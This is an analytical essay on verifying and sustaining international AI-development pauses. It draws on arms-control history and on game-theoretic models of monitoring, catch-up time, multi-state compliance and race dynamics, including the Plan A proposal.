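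An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state under inspection. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 5 if caught. It will comply only if its chance of getting caught is above two thirds. Now suppose that any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of finding a breach would also show the rival how to win a war. No inspection can then satisfy both sides. If the military danger began only at 80 percent, an inspection with a chance between 67 and 80 percent of finding a breach would satisfy both.

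Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, the honest side would see the cheating at once and could respond as if there had been no deal. That assumption may be too optimistic for AI, because a country that had sent its researchers home would need time to restart.

In Iraq this problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman point out that the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown, and that the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible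 for concealing the weapons programmes also handled his personal security, so inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States might have led to his death.

A one-party state might have a similar worry about opening its data centres, since the same computers could run the software that watches its dissidents. If it refused, that would look like cheating even if it had stopped developing AI.

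### Missiles that satellites could count

The superpowers recognised this trade-off early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors.

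| Agreement | What it limited | How the two sides checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | The number of missile launchers | Satellites and other intelligence |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, including permanent monitoring of a missile factory in each country |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections and exchanges of data |
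| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year and exchanges of data |

The INF Treaty needed inspectors because many of the missiles it banned sat on mobile launchers, which could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled for much narrower access. The Americans designed a sensor for the Soviet factory that would show whether a missile coming out was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Both governments knew some violations might escape notice, but they thought the inspections were good enough.

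Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and three months before the treaty was signed, his officials were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that such doubts make agreements more likely. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

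If a state is 90 percent sure that its rival would cheat, it has little reason to negotiate. If political upheaval in the rival country lowers that figure to 60 percent, a deal may be worth the risk, but only with intrusive monitoring. States that used to trust each other respond to new doubt by putting their informal understandings in writing and adding light monitoring. The upheaval does not have to bring a friendlier leader to power in either case. By this argument, a new leader in Washington or Beijing could open the way to an AI agreement before anyone knew what that leader wanted.

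Political change can also end agreements. Inspections under New START stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals with no agreed limit.

Even a detected breach can take years to answer. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but didn't leave the treaty until 2019. It could wait because a few more Russian missiles didn't threaten American submarines, which could still have destroyed Russia. A government that expected a breach in AI to become decisive within months couldn't wait five years to respond.

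### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it.

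Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, later said that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the American government had no good way to show him that it wasn't.

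Negotiators spent the 1990s trying to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of its biological defence programme and its companies. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off, which is severe in biology because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

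### What inspectors could see of AI

A large data centre is in some ways easier to find than a missile. It uses as much electricity as a town. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, so inspectors could track them through sales records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to check, partly because developers will need more of it as AI becomes more capable.

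Inspectors would have to confirm that known data centres were doing only what their owners had declared, and that no large data centres had gone undeclared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of doing this into three groups: those a country can use alone, such as satellites; those that need access for inspectors; and those that need special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. Chips that reported their own location could later do part of this work.

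| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, counts, location signals | Smuggled chips, or chips sold before the records began |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity use, visits | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Logs, and monitoring devices attached to the chips | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Staff | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | A small, loyal team |
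| Algorithms | Access to code and research | An idea that its inventors keep to themselves |

Staff are a useful but unreliable source. Thousands of people knew about the Soviet biological programme, yet it stayed secret for more than a decade. Iraq's concealed weapons work became known only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Better algorithms are the hardest kind of advance to detect, because they can exist on a laptop or in somebody's head. They also weaken limits on everything else. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at a tenth of the compute needed for a dangerous model. If better algorithms halve that need every year, a dangerous model will fit under the cap after a little more than three years, without anybody breaking the rule.

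Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore propose banning research towards superintelligence as well as limiting training and tracking chips. They think their agreement would be technically sufficient today, but that new ways of developing AI could weaken it. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

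*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that inspectors will probably need to know more than how much compute went into a model or how a data centre divides its time between training and use. They would have to look more closely at what the chips were doing, which could expose trade secrets and military work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the main difficulties, along with proving that a country has no data centres beyond those it has shown inspectors.

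If a company keeps a finished model for its own use, outsiders may see no trace of it. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint hardest to sustain when the danger is barely large enough to justify it.

The strictest rule, a ban on all large-scale AI research, might need the least intrusive inspections. *AI 2040 transparency plan* notes that governments could enforce such a ban by declaring their computers and admitting inspectors, without showing anyone their algorithms. Inspectors wouldn't have to work out which research is safe, because no large computer would be allowed to do AI research. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that in the 1930s, a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a limit on tanks, but much more expensive for civilians.

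### How fast a follower catches up

An AI pause that is safe on its first day may become unsafe even if nobody cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this happens. A leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue to add chips and do safety research. The follower then secretly starts again, and the model calculates how long the follower would take to reach the point where the leader stopped.

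The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying the leader. If its own research adds *a* units of capability a month, the gap is *G* units, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up in

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

Suppose a follower is 6 units behind and starts by gaining 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying. It needs about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as it would at its initial rate, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

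Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. Two years into the pause, the follower's own research therefore adds 0.8 units a month instead of 0.2, and the formula gives a catch-up time of just over five months. The leader is as far ahead as on the first day but has less than half the time to respond. Gan's full model, in which more capable AI also speeds up research, gives catch-up times of 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

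### What the monitoring has to achieve

Gan uses the second half of the model to examine whether the two governments would pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach. Each government values survival at 1 and full control over what happens next at another 4, and it loses both in a catastrophe. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a government's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Its share of control | Value |
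|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | Half | 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival doesn't answer in time | 20% | All | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | Half | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 20% | None | 0.6 |

A joint pause, for instance, is worth 90 percent of 3, minus 0.2, or 2.5. Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

With monitoring, a country that cheats may get caught. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both race, so the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 percent. When the response window is 12 months, inspectors need only about a 3 percent chance of finding the breach in any one month. As the window shrinks they have to work faster, which costs more:

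| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Monthly chance of discovery needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.1% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.5% | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They begin to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

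That date moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart after finding a breach | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
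| The follower copies half as much and does more of its own research | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, so both governments will give up more to keep the pause and have less to gain by breaking it. The 31.8-month figure should be read differently from the others because it reflects the scheduled end of the pause, not a failure of monitoring. The pause lasts three years, and after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up.

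### How much to trust the dates

Gan assumed the inputs. The values that governments put on survival and control are invented, as is the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. The dates therefore illustrate how an agreement could run out of time, but they are not forecasts of how long one would last.

Some of the assumptions favour the agreement. With just enough monitoring to deter a breach, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that feared for its independence would hardly accept that risk. The two sides would need about six times as much monitoring to cut the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause. That much monitoring would lower each side's payoff by 5.2, while the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race.

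The model also counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes. It leaves out the secrets that inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle, and it assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

Other assumptions may make the agreement look weaker than it is. In Gan's model, a breach succeeds as soon as the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. But even if the leader noticed nothing and waited the full three years, it would still be the first to build AI better than human experts in every field. The breach is therefore decisive only if the follower can do lasting damage during its temporary lead.

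In Gan's model, a more dangerous race can make a pause harder to sustain. Gan tests a much higher risk, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in the model is then about 80 percent, twice the figure in the main example. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join a race that would probably kill everyone. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes believable after about six months. In this case, the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

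When the risk is much lower, at 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little that it can last only a few days at the original monitoring cost. A danger that is too great or too small can therefore undermine the agreement.

The model's finding that the window shrinks is firmer than any of its dates. If the leader stops advancing while both sides keep adding chips, a secret project that starts later has more compute and so needs less time. In this model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of compute would keep the window from shrinking, but both economies would lose the use of the chips they would otherwise have added.

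### Plan A's five-year pause

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a scenario that is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and stop large-scale AI research for about six months. They then resume under joint rules, with each side able to see the other's research. In 2035 they pause with AIs at the level of the best human experts and spend the next five years using them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the aim as giving the world time to prepare for superintelligence, since the group thinks people can't prevent it altogether.

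Five years is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. In the simplified version with a gap of 6 units, research would be 32 times as fast after five years, and the follower would need less than a month to catch up. No government could count on detecting a breach and responding to it in that time, even if monitoring cost very little.

But the two pauses differ in what a cheat could do. Gan's follower secretly restarts its whole national programme, with all the chips it has added since the pause began. Plan A is meant to prevent this by putting nearly every chip in data centres that the other side can audit. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its planners expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and the size of data centres. Inspectors in chip factories would make sure all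 new chips went to audited sites. The planners calculate that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Gan's equations suggest why control over new chips matters. Take a follower that is six months behind, can't copy the leader and hides 1.5 percent as much compute as the leader uses for research. If its hidden stock never grows, the follower needs about 41 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, whenever it starts. If the stock doubles every six months, the follower needs 21 months if it starts when the pause begins, but only eight if it starts two years later. Plan A's inspectors could therefore miss some old chips and still have years to respond, but a steady leak of new ones could eventually leave them only months.

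The monitoring might also be cheaper than Gan assumes. In Gan's example, it takes more than half of what each country gains from the pause, even at the start. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, and the later cost at perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the price of each new data centre. These estimates come from people who want the plan to succeed, and the estimates leave out the value of the secrets that auditors might learn. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the planners admit to "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

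They also expect that the agreement could break down openly. Alexander cites New START as a reason not to let a pause drag on for decades, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the planners' view that "treaties can't last forever". The planners want neither side to keep the new data centres if the deal fails. China would build its new centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each side's army could quickly seize the other's. Each country would destroy its own chips to stop the other from taking them.

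This arrangement has to work, because Plan A calls for many new data centres while the agreement lasts. If the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the two countries would start racing again with far more compute than before. Thomas Larsen, one of the planners, accepts that building them makes sense only if secret projects are a serious danger and both the monitoring and the destruction of chips are reliable. A government that doubted either condition would do better to stop building, which would also slow Gan's clock.

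Nothing Washington and Beijing agreed at their 2026 summits would let either inspect the other's data centres. According to Alexander, the planners think China would accept Plan A partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. Washington would give up its lead and have less time to catch a cheat. In Gan's example, if the two countries were equal in both AI and compute and monitoring stayed at its original cost, no pause could hold if a six-month lead were decisive, but one could hold for about a year if a decisive lead took twelve months.

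## Do more than two states make restraint harder?

Plan A and most formal models of restraint deal with two states, the United States and China. An agreement between them would achieve little if a third country could soon build the AI that both had agreed not to build. As more countries gain that ability, more of them have to keep their promises at the same time.

### How promises multiply

Suppose each state in an agreement keeps its word with probability 0.9, whatever the others do:

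| States in the agreement | Chance that all comply | Reliability each would need for an 81% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 98% |

A state knows its own intentions, so it need only worry about the others. In an agreement of five, there is a 66 percent chance that the other four all comply. How much confidence a state needs before joining depends on how much it fears being left behind. Suppose one breach would harm it as much as a racing rival does in the trust dilemma. A state that needs 50 percent confidence could then join an agreement of up to seven states. A state that sees a 25 percent chance that a rival's lead would be ruinous needs 75 percent confidence, so it could join an agreement of at most three.

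Real states don't decide independently. If the same event, such as a discovery that made AI far more profitable, would tempt all five, they might all comply or all cheat, and the chance that all five comply could be as high as 90 percent. If each had a different reason to cheat, and no two ever cheated together, that chance would be only 50 percent.

Punishing a cheat is also harder in a larger group. When one of two states breaks an agreement, the other can restart its own programme without threatening anyone else. In a group of five, restarting also threatens the three other states that kept their word. The group could cut off trade with the cheat instead, but each member would prefer the others to bear the cost.

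### More teams in the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams with no agreement between them. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

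In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that gives up a little safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams don't change the gain from cutting corners, but they reduce the cost, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness.

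In the next table, *e* is 0.5, so a rival's safe AI is worth half as much to a state as its own. The table also sets μ to 1, so the largest possible difference in capability matters as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
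| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Adding teams can instead lower the risk when capability matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With ten teams, the risk rises to 34 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues' result applies only to serious contenders. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a country far behind both makes no difference. The teams in the model can't agree to hold back, so it describes what happens if an agreement fails or never exists.

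### The smallest group that gains by holding back

The economist Thomas Schelling asked in 1973 how many people have to restrain themselves before they benefit from doing so, even if everyone else carries on. In ice hockey, one of his examples, players went without helmets because the others did, although many would have welcomed a rule requiring everyone to wear one.

If one of ten equal states holds back, it loses 3 in growth and influence, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe by an amount worth 1 to every state, including itself.

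| States that hold back | Value to each of them | Value to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | – |

A group needs at least four states for its members to gain from holding back. The states outside it gain more than its members do, so every state would rather be outside. But if one of the four left, the other three would gain nothing by holding back and would probably stop too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 1, so it has reason to stay. In a group of five, a state that left would get 4 instead of 2, because the other four would still gain by holding back. A voluntary agreement may therefore shrink to the smallest group whose members gain, well short of the number that would be best for everyone.

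The group can be smaller if some states' restraint matters more than others'. Suppose restraint by each of two leading states is worth 2 to every state, and restraint by each of the other eight is worth only 0.1. The two leaders gain 1 each by holding back together, even if no other state joins them. The other eight would lose by holding back without the leaders.

These sums assume that each state adds a separate share of the risk. But if a single superintelligence could ruin everyone and nine out of ten states held back, they would only delay the danger until the tenth built one. An agreement would then have to include every state that could build one during the period it is meant to cover.

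### How many states matter for AI

The AI race probably has two leading states at present, the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, and China had 15 percent. By the end of that year, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also places the two countries far ahead of all others in developing AI.

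Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea matter because of what they make, even though none of them is close to building superintelligence. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need. An agreement could use these suppliers to control new chips.

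Countries other than the United States and China have a small share of the world's AI chips, but that share is still a large number of chips. Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip. If these countries still had a tenth of that, they would have the equivalent of 1.7 million. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The other countries' chips would be enough for 17 of the largest such projects at once, if their many owners pooled them.

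Better algorithms could enlarge the group quickly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Suppose that a dangerous model now takes 100,000 chips, and that three countries have that many, twelve have 10,000 and forty have 1,000. (These numbers of countries are invented.) Even if each country keeps its word with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them comply falls as the group grows:

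| Chips needed | Countries able to build it | Chance that all comply | Time until then if the need falls 3× a year | If it falls 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 | 94% | Now | Now |
| 10,000 | 12 | 78% | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 1,000 | 40 | 45% | 4.2 years | 13 months |

The group would grow even faster if a dangerous model's files leaked. Running a model takes only a few chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict training before such a model exists. He also wants them to keep chip-making concentrated and to let small customers rent computing power instead of buying chips.

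Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt, but much of his advice would also suit a government that hadn't decided whether to stop. He expects Washington and Beijing could each bring their allies into an agreement. That would become harder if more countries followed neither. Some countries might also stockpile chips because they expected a ban.

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that addresses countries that don't join. Only members could own chips or factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Members would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop other countries from building it.

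### Which followers gamble

Countries behind the leader will respond differently depending on how far behind and how hostile they are. In the working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that can each use a new technology at once or wait until they understand it better. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival time to win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that again measures enmity.

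A simplified version of their calculation shows when a follower gambles. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it acts now, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a figure from one of their examples, and some chance *w* of winning. Otherwise it loses anyway. It does better to gamble if *e*(0.11 + *w*) is more than 0.11:

| Cost of losing | 2% chance of winning | 10% chance | 40% chance |
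|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (mild rivals) | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 0.5 | Waits | Waits | Gambles |
| 0.8 (bitter rivals) | Waits | Gambles | Gambles |

A follower that is far behind holds back because taking risks would hardly improve its chances, and a friendly follower holds back because it can tolerate losing. A follower is dangerous when it is hostile and close enough to have a real chance of winning. In Stafford and colleagues' full model, a follower can also catch up by waiting, which makes it more patient than in the table. If it catches up, it may take fewer risks because it can then compete with a version it understands better. An even race between bitter rivals can therefore be safer than one with a capable follower.

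With three states, one leader and two followers is safest when enmity is low or the followers' technology is poor. When enmity is high and even the older technology works well, it is safest for all three to be level. In between, two leaders and one follower can be safest. Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra competitors make a close race more dangerous, because each has less chance of winning if it waits for a safe version.

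China is a few months behind the United States and distrusts it, so it is closer to the follower that gambles than to the one that gives up. Britain and Japan are American allies and much further behind. The model partly supports Anthropic's hope that a larger American lead would make the race calmer, because a follower with no chance stops taking risks. But a lead that left China losing yet still able to compete could be worse than a close race. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their results to decide which side to help, and think reducing hostility may work better.

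Sharing safety research with followers can also backfire. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. They can both hold back if that chance is above about 20 percent. A safety improvement that cut the chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore raise the total risk.

### Technology in return for restraint

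A leader in an AI race might persuade a follower to stop by sharing some of what it knows. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, a leader and a follower are both trying to reach "transformative" AI, a breakthrough that would change the balance between them. Under the bargain, the follower does no research of its own, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

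The follower gets useful technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to fear being overtaken. Both also face fewer accidents, because only one side is testing new designs.

Paying the follower to stay out of the race often wouldn't work as well as sharing technology with it. If the leader paid, the gap between them would grow until the follower could no longer threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the follower can still threaten to race.

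Sometimes the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, winning the race brings a state 1 in every later period and losing it costs 4:

| Follower's distance behind, in discoveries | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The follower prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking |
| 2 | Both accept the bargain |
| 3 or more | The leader stops sharing, because it expects to win anyway |

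If the harm from losing is only 1, the bargain fails whatever the gap. The follower would always accept it, but the leader wouldn't keep sharing because it has too little to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this bargain easier. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which it works even though the leader can't see whether the follower is doing secret research.

China may be too close behind the United States to accept such terms, and most other countries are too far behind for the United States to need a bargain with them, unless it fears accidents in their laboratories. The bargain also restrains only the follower. The leader keeps working towards the breakthrough, so the follower has to trust it to control the result and not to abuse its position.

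The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Many countries without the bomb objected that it would permanently divide the world into countries allowed to have nuclear weapons and countries forbidden to. American intelligence thought some of the countries without the bomb could build one within a decade. The superpowers therefore added a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a duty to share it. They also promised to negotiate on giving up their own weapons, but set no date.

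In 1963 President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear powers could grow greatly within ten years. Today there are nine, and about 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

It's unclear how much of this shared technology explains. Stafford and Trager cite one historian, Swango, who denies that the treaty was such a trade, because the United States hadn't committed itself to helping members and did help some non-members. Several studies have found that countries that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek the bomb. But one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely, and suppliers began to insist on membership after India's test in 1974. Alliances mattered too. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but the United States had promised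 to protect them.

AI would be harder to divide in this way. A country can run a power station without learning everything it needs for a bomb, but a model that is good at civilian programming may also help build the next model. Washington could keep the model itself and offer access over the internet, but it could withdraw that access at any time.

### What middle powers are asking for

Countries behind the United States and China in AI have begun to organise. Writers on AI call them middle powers, although scholars have never settled on a definition, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from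 the United States or China. They asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passed certain levels of ability.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants each country to act anyway by banning the most dangerous work and shutting out companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

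A smaller group met in Paris in November. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for testing the most powerful models and a public collection of results, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Shared tests could later help define the limits in an agreement, but these commitments do not set a pace for development.

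Trade may give middle powers more influence than declarations do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet safety standards that outsiders can verify. This kind of pressure depends on how many customers a coalition has rather than how many chips. If the standards would cost a company 10 percent of its revenue, a coalition that provided 20 percent of that revenue could make it comply, even if no member had a leading model. Like other threats to cut off trade, this one would be weaker against a government close to a decisive advantage.

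### Five navies and one treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that more than two rivals can agree to stop a race. The United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger battleships after the First World War. At the opening of the Washington conference in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 ships, built or planned. Three months later they signed a treaty with France and Italy that stopped most battleship building for ten years and set these limits:

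| Country | Battleships and battle cruisers (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

An agreement among these five countries was enough because they had nearly all the world's modern battleships. Germany had lost its fleet, and no other country could build a rival one quickly. Battleships also took years to build, and everyone could see them under construction.

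Choosing a ratio is harder with three states than with two. Two states that fear only each other can both accept equality. But if three states each have 100 ships, any one of them would face 200 if the other two joined forces. No ratio lets all three match the other two combined. The Americans worried about this in 1921 because Britain and Japan were allies. The Washington Naval Conference replaced that alliance with a looser pact that included the United States and France, which made it much easier for the Americans to accept equality with Britain.

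The treaty moved part of the race to other ships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have. All five navies began to build cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not join those limits. A limit on the largest AI training runs might similarly push states towards smaller models, better algorithms or military robots.

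Many Japanese naval officers never accepted the ratio. They had wanted 70 percent of American strength instead of 60, but American codebreakers had learned during the talks that Tokyo would settle for less. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. Japan then began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000. The withdrawal of one important member had ended battleship limits that had held for nearly fifteen years.

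### Alliances and matching

A state that can't keep up with a stronger rival can join others who fear the same rival instead of racing or surrendering. Political scientists call both arming and forming alliances "balancing". Many realists expect balancing to stop any state from dominating the rest.

William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested this in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight cases from outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian empire, the rise of Rome and ancient China. They found that one state often came to dominate and stayed dominant for a long time. Threatened states tried to balance against it but often failed, because each hoped that others would do the fighting, many recognised the danger too late, and rulers avoided copying a rival's reforms if doing so threatened their own position at home. When no empire formed, it was often because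 a conqueror couldn't govern what it had taken or because new states had entered the system from outside.

Victoria Tin-bor Hui, one of the nine, had compared China's Warring States with early modern Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). In the fourth century BC, the state of Qin adopted mass conscription, direct taxation and close control of its population, borrowing some of these reforms from its rival Wei. The other states reformed less thoroughly. They repeatedly formed alliances against Qin, but Qin broke them with bribes, threats and separate peace offers. Between 230 and 221 BC, it conquered its six remaining major rivals one after another. The last, Qi, had stood aside while the others fell.

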